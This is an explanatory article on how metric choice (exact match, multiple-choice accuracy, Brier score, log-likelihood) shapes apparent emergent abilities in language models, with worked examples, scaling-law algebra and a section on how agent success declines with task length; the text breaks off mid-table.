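# Emergent Abilities in Language Models: How the Choice of Metric Shapes Them and How to Evaluate Them Reliably

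## What emergent abilities are and how they are measured

An emergent ability of a large language model is one that smaller models lack and that researchers had no reason to expect from the smaller models' results. The term caught on in 2022, after researchers noticed that a small model could fail nearly every question of some kind, a model ten times larger could fail them too, and the next larger model would get most of them right. They have argued ever since about how much of such a jump happens in the model and how much comes from the way people score its answers.

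### Language models, loss and scale

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) have a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At each point in a text, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the probabilities add up to one. To produce text, a program uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

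Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that the token that really comes next gets more probability. The yardstick is cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability of the correct next token over a text of T tokens:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(\text{correct token at position } t)$$

A probability of 0.5 on the right token adds 0.69 to the sum, a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, and certainty adds nothing.

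Scale means the size of the training effort. Researchers measure it in parameters (N), tokens of training data (D) or training compute (C), the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that training takes. Kaplan and colleagues estimate C at roughly 6ND. GPT-3, the OpenAI model introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

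As scale grows, loss falls with striking regularity, and a formula that describes the fall is a scaling law. For models with plenty of data, Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law in the number of parameters:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

Here N_c is a constant that depends on the vocabulary and the way of splitting text into tokens. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. That is slow going (halving the loss would take some thirteen doublings, or about 9,000 times as many parameters), but it is dependable, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. A more recent textbook form, in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), adds a floor that no amount of scale removes:

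$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

The same work treats the law as a local empirical model because the slope can differ between regimes. Why a power law fits at all is a separate research question. One popular suggestion, which *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reviews, is that the training text itself contains power laws, such as the distribution of word frequencies.

A scaling law forecasts loss, but not when a model will first be able to add. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) reported that loss correlates with usefulness on average, but that predicting when a model will show a specific skill was largely impossible.

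### The 2022 definition

Researchers test whether a model has a skill with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with reference answers and a scoring rule. A plain language model can only continue text, so each question must be written as text to continue. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), the model completes the text "The Swahili translation of 'artificial intelligence' is". Brown and colleagues popularised few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples before the question. The examples show the model what kind of answer to give without changing its parameters.

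Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) surveyed such results in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* and gave the definition that most later work uses. Under this definition, an ability is emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is ...", so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. They took the idea from the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different", about how quantitative changes can become qualitative ones. On a scaling curve, which plots performance against scale, performance stays flat near random guessing and then rises well above it.

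In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) named the two parts of the definition sharpness and unpredictability. Sharpness means that an ability seems to go instantly from absent to present. Unpredictability means that nobody could have foreseen the scale at which this happens. Either property can occur without the other, since someone with the right formula can predict a steep rise, and a gradual rise can still surprise people.

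Applying the definition takes judgement, because someone has to decide what counts as "near random". Two of Wei's co-authors did this by hand for the 210 tasks of one benchmark. The scale at which an ability emerges also depends on the model. On 14 tasks, Google's PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3, with 175 billion, stayed close to it. Some later researchers define emergence by a model's loss or internal mechanisms instead, but Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, say Wei and colleagues' definition is still the most used in the academic literature.

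Three-digit addition is the standard example. Brown and colleagues tested eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 2,000 random problems and required the exact answer. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) highlighted how abruptly accuracy rose with model size. Every model under 6 billion parameters got less than 1% right, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Memorised sums can't account for much of this, since Brown and colleagues found only 17 of the 2,000 problems in the training data. The wrong answers often had a missing carry, which also looks more like a mistake in calculation than a failure to recall a memorised answer.

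Ganguli and colleagues' second case is MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers 57 subjects, from law to mathematics. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. In DeepMind's Gopher family, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, while the largest, with 280 billion, scored 60%. Both cases are now dated, and current frontier models add three-digit numbers without difficulty. The cases still matter because the debate about emergence developed around them.

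Ganguli and colleagues considered these jumps consistent with the smooth fall of the loss. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the overall loss changes slowly, much as the weather on a given day varies more than the seasonal average. This explains how a jump is possible but, as they acknowledged, not when one will happen.

### From a question to a point on the curve

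A score such as 80% results from a series of steps, and people make choices at nearly all of them. For example, one of Brown and colleagues' problems is 556 plus 497.

A test starts with a prompt. To test GPT-3 on three-digit addition, Brown and colleagues used prompts such as "Q: What is 556 plus 497? A:", preceded by solved sums. GPT-3 scored 80% with fifty solved sums and about 65% with one. The wording, the number of examples and the particular examples are all part of the test. Even stray spaces can shift a score, according to *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024).

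The model then returns token probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correct answer 1053 consists of two tokens, "10" and "53". The model gives "10" a probability of 0.8. After "10", it gives 0.45 to "43" and 0.40 to "53". The probability of the whole correct answer is therefore 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32. An evaluator can stop here and work with the probabilities, but Biderman and colleagues point out that many commercial interfaces withhold them.

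Otherwise, a decoding rule turns the probabilities into an output. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token each time, which here produces 1043, the sum with a carry missing. Random sampling would produce 1053 about a third of the time. For free-form answers, Brown and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several candidate strings (four in their case) as it generates and returns the best one.

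A slightly larger model might swap the two close probabilities, assigning 0.45 to "53" and 0.40 to "43". The probability of the correct answer then rises only from 0.32 to 0.36, but the greedy output changes from wrong to right.

For multiple-choice questions, the evaluator usually computes the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation and takes the most probable one as its answer, so the model doesn't have to write anything. The evaluator must also choose how to compare these probabilities, because longer options contain more tokens and so tend to have lower probabilities. Brown and colleagues mostly compared the likelihood per token. On three datasets, they instead divided each option's probability by its probability without the question, after finding that this raised scores on development data.

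The evaluator then scores the item. A strict rule gives 1043 a zero, but "1,053" and "The answer is 1053" are harder to score because they state the correct answer in a different form. Someone must write a program that finds the answer in the output, or leave the decision to a person or another model. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem. The same content can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising it are the models being tested.

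Then the evaluator averages the scores over items. This is simple for 2,000 sums, but MMLU's questions are divided into 57 subjects, and averaging over all questions gives a result several percentage points away from averaging over subjects. Papers often omit which average they used.

Finally, researchers plot the average as a point on a scaling curve and choose a horizontal axis, such as training compute or parameter count. Chinchilla, another DeepMind model, has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but took similar compute to train, so the two are close together when plotted by compute and far apart when plotted by parameters. The curve also depends on which model sizes have been trained. Brown and colleagues trained no models between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so their curve for addition can't show where in that gap the improvement occurred.

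### The main metrics

Most of the dispute is about how each item is scored. The scoring rule is called the metric, and five metrics come up often.

| Metric | Definition | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if the whole output equals the reference answer, otherwise 0 | A perfect answer; a near miss earns the same as nonsense |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 1 if the correct option gets the highest probability, otherwise 0 | Putting the correct option first, by any margin |
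| Token edit distance | Number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the output into the reference answer; lower is better | Output that resembles the reference token by token |
| Log-likelihood | Logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the reference answer; higher is better | Probability on the right answer, even when the output is wrong |
| Brier score | Sum over the options of (p − y)², where p is the option's probability and y is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others; lower is better | Probability on the correct option and little on any single wrong one |

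Exact match and multiple-choice accuracy are hard metrics, meaning an answer gets full credit or none. Log-likelihood and the Brier score are continuous metrics, which change gradually as the model's probabilities change. Token edit distance is between the two, since it scores only the finished output, like exact match, but gives partial credit.

In the invented example, exact match rises from 0 to 1 and token edit distance falls from 1 to 0 between the smaller and the larger model, while the log-likelihood moves only from −1.14 to −1.02. Multiple-choice tasks show a similar pattern. If a model assigns a probability of 0.34 to the correct option and 0.36, 0.20 and 0.10 to the others, its accuracy is 0 and its Brier score is 0.62. Swapping the two highest probabilities raises accuracy to 1 but improves the Brier score only to 0.58.

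### Why the dispute matters

The shape of these curves matters because developers train small models before large ones, partly to learn what the large ones will be like. If abilities arrive without warning, tests on small models can't reveal a dangerous ability that the next model will have. Ganguli and colleagues considered this a serious problem for safety assurance, and Schaeffer and colleagues, who doubt that emergence is real, describe the same danger. But if a finer measure improves steadily while the hard score is still zero, small models can provide some warning, provided developers know which measure to watch and how it translates into the score they care about.

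Researchers began to doubt the metrics at about the same time the term appeared. BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tasks, came out in 2022, and Berti and colleagues report that its creators had already seen abrupt leaps disappear under smoother metrics that allow partial credit. Wei and colleagues checked six of the tasks and found that on all of them, the loss on the correct answers fell with scale, even among small models whose hard scores stayed close to random. They also noted that this didn't explain why the hard scores rose sharply or predict at what scale they would. A year later, Schaeffer and colleagues went much further, claiming that the researcher's choice of metric creates the jumps.

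## Exact-match scoring and multi-step answers

Schaeffer and colleagues based their 2023 argument on simple arithmetic. Most answers consist of several tokens, and exact match gives credit only if every token is right. The chance of getting them all right stays tiny until the chance of getting each one right is already high. A family of models can therefore get steadily better at predicting individual tokens while its exact-match score stays near zero and then climbs steeply.

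### From a smooth loss to a steep score

The derivation starts with a scaling law. Suppose that the average loss per token on some task, written ℓ here, falls as a power law in the number of parameters N, where c and a are positive constants:

$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{c}{N}\right)^{a}$$

Undoing the logarithm in the loss gives p, the probability of the correct token:

$$p(N) = e^{-\ell(N)}$$

As N grows, p rises smoothly towards 1. Schaeffer and colleagues use the power law only as an illustration, and another smooth decrease in the loss would work just as well.

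Now take a task whose answer has L tokens. If the model has the same chance p at every token, and success at one token has no bearing on success at the next, the chance of getting them all right is a product:

$$\text{exact match} \approx p^{L}$$

The expected number of wrong tokens is a sum:

$$\text{wrong tokens} \approx L(1-p)$$

Token edit distance comes close to the second quantity. It runs slightly higher in practice, because a model can also write too many tokens or too few. For an answer of five tokens, the formulas give these values:

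| Chance p of a correct token | Loss per token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3.1% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 16.8% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 59.0% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 95.1% | 0.05 |

For a five-token answer, raising per-token accuracy p from 0.5 to 0.7 removes one wrong token on average, as does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9. But the first increase adds 14 percentage points to exact match and the second adds 42. In general, for an answer of L tokens, a small gain in p raises exact match by about Lp^(L−1) times that gain. With five tokens, this factor is 0.3 at p = 0.5 and 3.3 at p = 0.9, while the average number of wrong tokens falls at the same rate at every p. Exact match rises later for longer answers, reaching 50% at p = 0.87 for five tokens and at p = 0.97 for twenty.

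### Rescoring GPT-3's answers

To test this, Schaeffer and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family on arithmetic, the best-known case of emergence. In March 2023, OpenAI let anyone query four of these models, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt.

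The researchers scored the same model outputs in two ways, so any difference between the curves has to come from the scoring. The familiar jump appeared under exact match for answers of four or five digits, while performance measured by token edit distance improved steadily with model size.

The formulas also predict that each extra token in an answer multiplies the exact-match score by roughly the same factor and adds a roughly constant amount to the edit distance. The data showed both patterns. The same paper reports that the weaker models had small but non-zero scores when tested on more questions, and that most of the claimed jumps on BIG-Bench occurred under hard metrics.

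This is good evidence about two tasks and four now-obsolete models, but weaker evidence about emergence in general, which people often cite it for. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still presents the metric argument as the main challenge to sudden emergence, and describes the underlying loss and token probabilities as following a smooth, predictable power law. Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that power law for their illustration, and their GPT-3 experiment measured edit distance rather than loss or token probabilities.

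### Making jumps on purpose

If a metric can create a jump in scores, researchers should be able to produce one where nobody has seen any. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this idea on image tasks because they knew of no reports of abrupt improvement in vision models.

Schaeffer et al. (2023) trained autoencoders, networks that squeeze an image through a narrow layer and then try to reconstruct it. On CIFAR100, a collection of small photographs, the average squared error fell smoothly as they widened the narrow layer. They then scored the networks by the share of test images whose error was below a cutoff. For certain cutoffs, this score stayed low across the smaller networks and then rose sharply.

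Their other two experiments used all-correct scoring. In one, transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learned to classify handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection. Their accuracy on single characters rose gradually with network size, but the score jumped when a sequence earned credit only if every character in it was classified correctly. The same happened when small convolutional networks classified handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, especially when the researchers plotted only a few network sizes.

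The p^L formula applies most directly to the digit experiment, because the images are separate test items and the network classifies each one individually. The autoencoder experiment uses a threshold rather than a product of probabilities. In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares this kind of case to an athlete jumping a hurdle. The height the athlete can jump grows continuously with training, but the probability of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply at some point.

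A hard metric alone can therefore turn gradual improvement into a jump, but this does not show that it did so in any particular published case. Exact match would also jump if p itself rose from 0.5 to 0.99 between two neighbouring models, and a reader could not tell from the exact-match curve alone which had happened.

### Where the errors fall

Schaeffer and colleagues say that token errors are not independent and that the error rate varies along an answer. They kept the approximation that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate because its curves resembled the published ones. The accuracy of this approximation depends on where the token errors fall.

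The formula's use of multiplication needs no assumption. When a program samples an answer from the model's own probabilities, the chance of producing the correct answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each taken after the correct tokens that precede it. In the example of 556 plus 497, this product was 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32. Replacing these probabilities with one average p introduces error, because the chance of success varies both within an answer and between questions.

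Variation in accuracy within an answer makes the formula overestimate exact match. If a model always gets seven digits of an eight-digit sum right and the remaining one wrong, its accuracy per digit is 87.5%, so the formula gives an exact match of 34%, but the true figure is zero. *Tokenization counts* (2024) reports a similar pattern on sums whose result is longer than the numbers being added, where the model always got the first three digits right and the fourth one wrong.

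Multiplication errors are also unevenly distributed across the digits of the answer. In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024), two Llama 2 models confidently predicted the first digit of 592 × 392 = 232,064 but failed on the last, which only requires multiplying 2 by 2. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) reports that two somewhat newer models were least accurate on the middle digits of a product, especially with longer numbers.

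Variation in p between questions has the opposite effect, raising the score above what the formula predicts. Suppose a model has p = 0.99 on half of the five-token questions in a test and p = 0.5 on the other half. The average p is 0.745, for which the formula gives 23%, but the real score is the average of 95.1% and 3.1%, or 49%. The expected number of wrong tokens per question is about 1.3, the same as for a model with p = 0.745 on every question, so average edit distance can't distinguish the two models.

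*AI-rithmetic* (2026) suggests that errors in addition are independent at "close carries", positions where the digits to the right only just force a carry or only just fail to. Its simple model assumes a fixed chance of a mistake at each close carry and no mistakes elsewhere. The researchers tested this on sums with exactly 15 close carries by counting how many a language model got through before its first carry error. For some models the counts matched what independent errors at a fixed rate would produce, while several did better than that at the last close carry. For the models that matched, exact match is still a power of p, but the exponent is the number of close carries, so a long sum without any would be easy. Small models also seem to do worse at multiplication when there are more carries, according to *Close enough?* (2026), which tested two Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 and 2 billion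 parameters.

### How steep the formula can get

There is a further limit, which follows from the algebra. Putting the power law into p^L gives

$$p^{L} = e^{-L\,(c/N)^{a}} = e^{-\left(L^{1/a}\,c/N\right)^{a}}$$

so a longer answer has exactly the same effect as a larger constant c. On a logarithmic axis, the usual choice for scale, the whole curve slides to the right and keeps its shape. More of its flat beginning comes into view among the models tested, but the climb is no steeper than before.

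How steeply exact match can rise with model size depends only on the exponent a. With the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found for text in general, a tenfold increase in parameters could raise exact match by at most about 6 percentage points, however long the answer. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% between the two largest models, which would require an exponent of about 0.93.

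The conversion is rough because Brown and colleagues searched for likely answers instead of sampling them, and a search can settle on an answer that is only slightly more likely than the alternatives. Counting digits avoids this problem. If each sum had four digits and errors were independent, the chance of getting a digit right would have had to rise from 53% to 95% between the two models. Exact-match scoring can explain why earlier progress was hard to see, but not why the models improved so much faster at digits than at text.

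Schaeffer and colleagues later softened their claim about metric choice. In their May 2023 preprint, they called it "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the version published at NeurIPS later that year, they called it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". In both versions, they warn readers not to conclude that language models cannot have emergent abilities. In the later one, they add that some abilities might really appear abruptly, while others only seem to because of the metric.

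### When only a complete answer counts

Jason Wei, who led the 2022 survey of emergent abilities, accepted in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023) that some jumps become smooth under softer metrics, but argued that exact match is often what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei saw little use in giving it partial credit and thought any rule for doing so would be arbitrary. Benchmarks also influence research, so Wei wanted them to measure the behaviour people care about.

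The argument for exact-match scoring is persuasive for a sum that goes straight into an invoice. But it doesn't refute Schaeffer and colleagues' factual claim, because a score can be the right one to care about and still conceal steady progress. Wei conceded this, writing that a smooth surrogate metric would be very significant if it could predict the exact-match score, but had seen no substantial evidence that one could. Wei also objected that smooth curves on some tasks don't establish smooth curves on all of them.

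Barak goes further in defending hard metrics, arguing that some tasks themselves require every step to succeed. In a long chain of reasoning, one mistake can derail all the steps after it. For such tasks, p^L describes the chance of success regardless of how the answer is scored. The steep curve then reflects what the model can accomplish, even if its accuracy on each step improves gradually.

Barak points out that forecasting with the formula requires knowing the steps of a task and measuring p on each. In an addition problem, each digit of the correct answer is a step. But people may not know how to break down a hard proof or an unfamiliar programming problem until they have solved it. Barak concludes that even a precise forecast of a model's loss may not be enough to predict which tasks the model will solve that one trained with a tenth of the compute could not.

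The two sides agree on nearly all the mathematics. They disagree about whether a jump in the overall score counts as emergence when the components of that score improve smoothly. Under the 2022 definition, the answer depends on whether anyone could have predicted the jump. Barak argues that smooth improvement in the components is of little help to forecasters who can't identify them.

### Long agent tasks

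The same arithmetic applies to agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps, usually with tools such as a browser or a command line. If a single bad step ruins the task, steps take the place of tokens. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula around to find the task length H at which the success rate falls to s:

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

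A model that gets 90% of steps right can complete a 7-step task about half the time. At 99% accuracy per step, it can complete 69 steps with the same success rate, and at 99.9% about 690. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% would barely show on a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long. On a 100-step task, it raises the success rate from 37% to 90%. A benchmark of long tasks can therefore show a jump when short tests look saturated.

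Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a similar rule fitted data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents. METR measures a task's length by how long a human takes to complete it. If the risk of failure per minute is constant, doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks will complete a quarter of its two-hour tasks. The best agent in this early-2025 data had a 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks.

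The product rule often describes well how success declines with length. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three kinds of curve across 36 combinations of model and task, and constant proportional decline fitted best in 28. In the rest, success held up until some critical length and then dropped. But a good fit doesn't mean that the chance of success at each step is constant, and direct measurements suggest that it often isn't.

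Sinha and colleagues gave models the simple task of looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, yet fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors after 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, about half would still have been free of errors after 69 turns. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the conversation, models made more mistakes afterwards, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected. Under all-or-nothing scoring, such follow-on errors don't lower the score further, because the run has already failed. But accuracy also fell over a long conversation when the history contained no mistakes, and that decline does lower the score.

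*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that step accuracy p can depend on the number of steps L. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B worked through chains of small calculations, with 100 chains and eight runs of each. It got every step right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, but got those same 24 steps right in only 573 of 800 when they formed the first half of a 48-step chain. A follow-up traced most of the difference to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. An estimate of success on the long chains based on step accuracy in the short ones would have been too high.

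In other settings, agents do much better than the product rule predicts. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on tasks made of up to 20 subtasks that use simulated web services. They measured the success rate on each subtask separately, multiplied the rates, and compared the result with the success rate on the full chain. The prediction was almost exact for two subtasks, but for twenty it was 41.4%, while the agents succeeded in 74.4% of runs.

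Part of that gap comes from the grading, which checks the final result and the earlier steps it depends on but doesn't require every intermediate subtask. Wan and colleagues also think that success is correlated within a task, so a model that completes the early subtasks tends to complete the later ones. In 77% of the failed 20-subtask runs, the agent brought the simulated services to the correct final state but reported the answer incorrectly. Nearly all of those runs came from two of the nine simulated environments in the analysis.

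Agents can also go back and fix a mistake, which isn't possible when a program compares a finished sum with the reference. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. No response to a flagged problem removed the error. These results fit the assumption that one mistake is fatal, but a sample of failed runs can't show how often agents recover and succeed.

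We also can't tell from the curve of success against task length how the risk of failure changes during a task. Ord withdrew the constant-risk hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton fitted the METR data better with a risk that falls over time. Zhao then proved that the same kind of curve can arise when every task has a constant risk but some tasks are riskier than others, just as a mixture of easy and hard sums raises exact match above p^L. The uncertainty is greatest when an agent has to be highly reliable. For a 99% success rate, two curves that fit the METR data about equally well give maximum task lengths that differ by a factor of twenty.

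## Multiple-choice scoring and the wrong options

The product rule applies to answers of several tokens and tasks of several steps. An MMLU answer can be a single letter, so L is 1 and p^L is p. MMLU scores still jumped, and this isn't unusual for multiple-choice tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed hand-labelled BIG-Bench jumps in 2023 and found that more than 92% appeared under multiple-choice accuracy or, less often, exact match. Part of that share may only reflect how popular the two metrics are, but the multiple-choice jumps show that long answers can't be the whole explanation.

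Multiple-choice accuracy compares the correct option with the wrong options, called distractors. The score can therefore change when the distractors gain or lose probability, even if the correct option's probability stays the same.

### Many near-ties at once

Accuracy on a single question is either 0 or 1, so it can only change in a step. A published curve averages over many questions, and if each one flips at a different scale, the average changes gradually. It jumps only if many questions flip between the same two models, which can happen when the correct option and a wrong one are nearly tied on many of them.

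Suppose a test has 100 four-option questions. On 40 of them, a model assigns a probability of 0.30 to the correct option, 0.32 to the strongest distractor and 0.19 to each of the other two. On each of these 40, the next larger model moves 0.03 from the strongest distractor to the correct option, and nothing else changes. Accuracy rises by 40 percentage points, while the average Brier score improves by only 0.02. If the gaps between the correct option and the strongest distractor had ranged evenly from −0.5 to 0.5 across the 100 questions, the same shift on every question would have changed only about six answers from wrong to right.

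Near-ties are likely in a model that hasn't yet learned to answer with letters and so gives A, B, C and D similar probabilities.

### From log-probability to accuracy

To predict such a jump, a forecaster has to know how the gaps between options change with scale. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for the scoring step at which the link with scale weakens. The team included all three researchers from the 2023 paper.

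The calculation starts with the log-probability of the correct option c, the quantity closest to the training loss. It is computed for a single question, whereas the loss is averaged over a large body of text. Exponentiating it gives the probability p_vocab(c), where "vocab" means that the model assigns this probability when any text could come next.

The evaluator then discards everything that isn't on the list of options and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. This gives the correct option's share among the listed options:

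$$p_{\text{choices}}(c) = \frac{p_{\text{vocab}}(c)}{\sum_i p_{\text{vocab}}(i)}$$

The sum runs over all listed options i, including c. The last step is to compute a Brier score or an accuracy, using each option's share as its probability.

The early and late steps of scoring can give conflicting results. In an invented question with two options, the probability of the correct option doubles from a smaller model to a larger one, but the probability of the wrong option grows fivefold.

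| Quantity | Smaller model | Larger model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.02 | 0.04 | Better |
| Probability of the distractor | 0.01 | 0.05 | |
| Log-probability of the correct option | −3.91 | −3.22 | Better |
| Share of the correct option | 0.67 | 0.44 | Worse |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.22 | 0.62 | Worse |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | Worse |

The reversal comes from restricting the calculation to the listed options. The share depends only on the ratio between the options' probabilities, so it would have stayed at 0.67 if both had doubled. In the example, the two options' combined probability rises from 0.03 to 0.09, but the share does not reflect this increase. If this kind of growth is what follows scale most regularly, the restriction removes it and leaves only the options' probabilities relative to each other.

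### Correlation with compute, question by question

To measure the effect, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues scored five model families, with models of up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. In some families the models differ in size, while in others they are checkpoints, snapshots of one model at different points in its training. For each question, the researchers calculated how strongly the score correlated with training compute across the models in a family.

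The main example is ARC Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions. When the score was the log-probability of the correct option, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 in every model family examined. Converting log-probabilities to probabilities made no difference to rank correlations, which depend only on order. But when the score was the correct option's share of the probability given to the listed options, only about 40% of the questions were still above 0.75. Replacing that share with the Brier score changed little, while replacing it with accuracy lowered the correlations further.

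The other benchmarks followed a similar pattern. From strongest to weakest correlation, the order was log-probability, probability, share, Brier score and accuracy. Across four ways of summarising the correlations, this order held for at least 82.4% of benchmark and model family combinations using Pearson's correlation coefficient, 85.6% using Spearman's and 90.4% using Kendall's.

On ARC Challenge, then, much of the loss occurs before the hard metric is applied. It starts with the share, a continuous quantity, as soon as the wrong options are included in the calculation. The 2023 paper had instead blamed metrics that turn a smooth quantity into a step.

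The last drop, from the share to accuracy, is partly an effect of the method. A score that can only be 0 or 1 can't follow compute closely, even if it changes from 0 to 1 once as compute grows and never changes back. If the four largest of eight models get a question right and the rest get it wrong, the score's Spearman correlation with compute is 0.87. If only the largest gets it right, the correlation is 0.58, below the 0.75 threshold. This doesn't explain the fall from 90% to 40%, because the share can take any value between 0 and 1.

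Correlation is also only a proxy for predictability. It measures steady movement in one direction, so a question on which models first get worse and then better could have a low correlation even if the scores follow a regular curve. Some of the correlations are calculated from only six or seven checkpoints. The study did not test predictability directly by forecasting the performance of larger models from that of smaller ones.

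### How probability moves between the options

As compute increases, models usually assign more probability to both the correct and the incorrect options. This is plausible because the incorrect options in a chemistry question are also about chemistry, so a model trained on more chemistry text should assign all of them higher probability. But Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that, for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the incorrect ones can vary by many orders of magnitude.

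The score also depends on how the remaining probability is split among the distractors. In their example, the correct option of a four-option question has a probability of 0.4. If the rest is split evenly, each distractor gets 0.2 and accuracy is 1. If it all goes to one distractor, accuracy falls to 0 and the Brier score rises from 0.48 to 0.72. With four options, the answer is always scored as correct when the correct option's probability is above 0.5 and always as incorrect when it is below 0.25. In between, the result depends on the split.

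Some distractors attract probability because they would be correct if the question were worded slightly differently. Wu and Lo (2024) tested 56 models in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, and give the example of an MMLU question about the direction in which heat doesn't flow. The correct answer is that it doesn't flow from cold to hot without external energy. Models trained with less than about 3 × 10²² FLOP gave this option an average probability of 0.18, the lowest of the four. They gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct if the question didn't contain the word "doesn't".

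Wu and Lo think that small models overlook the negation. If so, a model that gets better at physics should do worse on this question until it is good enough to notice the negation. The negation can't be the only problem, though. Another distractor, which amounts to saying that heat never flows from cold to hot, also got 0.29, and choosing it doesn't require misreading the question.

Weak distractors have the opposite effect, because a model can reach the correct answer by rejecting the others. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) proposes measuring this by pooling the options of several questions, so that a model given five four-option questions has to match each one to an answer from a list of twenty. The chance of guessing a question correctly falls from 25% to 5%. A model that can identify the correct answer will still choose it, provided that no other option in the pool also answers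 the question, but a model that had picked it as the least implausible of four may now choose an answer from another question. The paper calls the resulting fall in accuracy the "elimination credit". A multiple-choice curve thus depends partly on how well the test's writers chose the wrong answers, and new distractors could move the jump without any change in the models.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest that forecasters might fit a separate trend to each incorrect option of each question. They leave open whether this would work, because the incorrect options' probabilities vary widely.

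### LaMDA and the limits of the Brier score

In 2023, the Brier score had looked like a remedy for sudden jumps in multiple-choice accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues examined LaMDA, a family of Google dialogue models, because BIG-Bench makes its outputs available. When they plotted LaMDA's Brier score on tasks where its multiple-choice accuracy jumped, the jumps disappeared.

The follow-up doesn't contradict this result, because the LaMDA curves are averages over a task's questions, while the 2024 correlations concern individual questions. Switching to the Brier score removes any step that accuracy adds, but it can't make the shares move steadily with compute. In terms of the 2022 definition, the Brier score can remove an emergent ability's sharpness but leave its unpredictability. It doesn't always remove the sharpness, since MMLU performance still jumps under a Brier-type score.

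Averaging then hides much of the remaining irregularity. Suppose each question's share differs from a smooth trend by about 0.2, up or down, independently of the other questions. The average over 400 questions differs by only about 0.01, so the curve looks smooth, but nobody could use it to predict which questions the next model will get right.

The probability of the correct answer can change this erratically on real questions. Wu and Lo list the probabilities that three Pythia models, trained on the same text in the same order, assigned to the options of several MMLU questions. One question asks what people make from cacao seeds. The 70-million-parameter model gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.37, the 160-million model 0.71, and the 1-billion model 0.32, level with "soy sauce". Wu and Lo chose this question to illustrate a rise and fall, so it isn't typical, but an average can be smooth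 even when it includes many questions like it.

A smooth average doesn't determine accuracy either. Take two invented models and four questions with two options each:

| Model | Shares of the correct option | Average share | Average Brier score | Accuracy |
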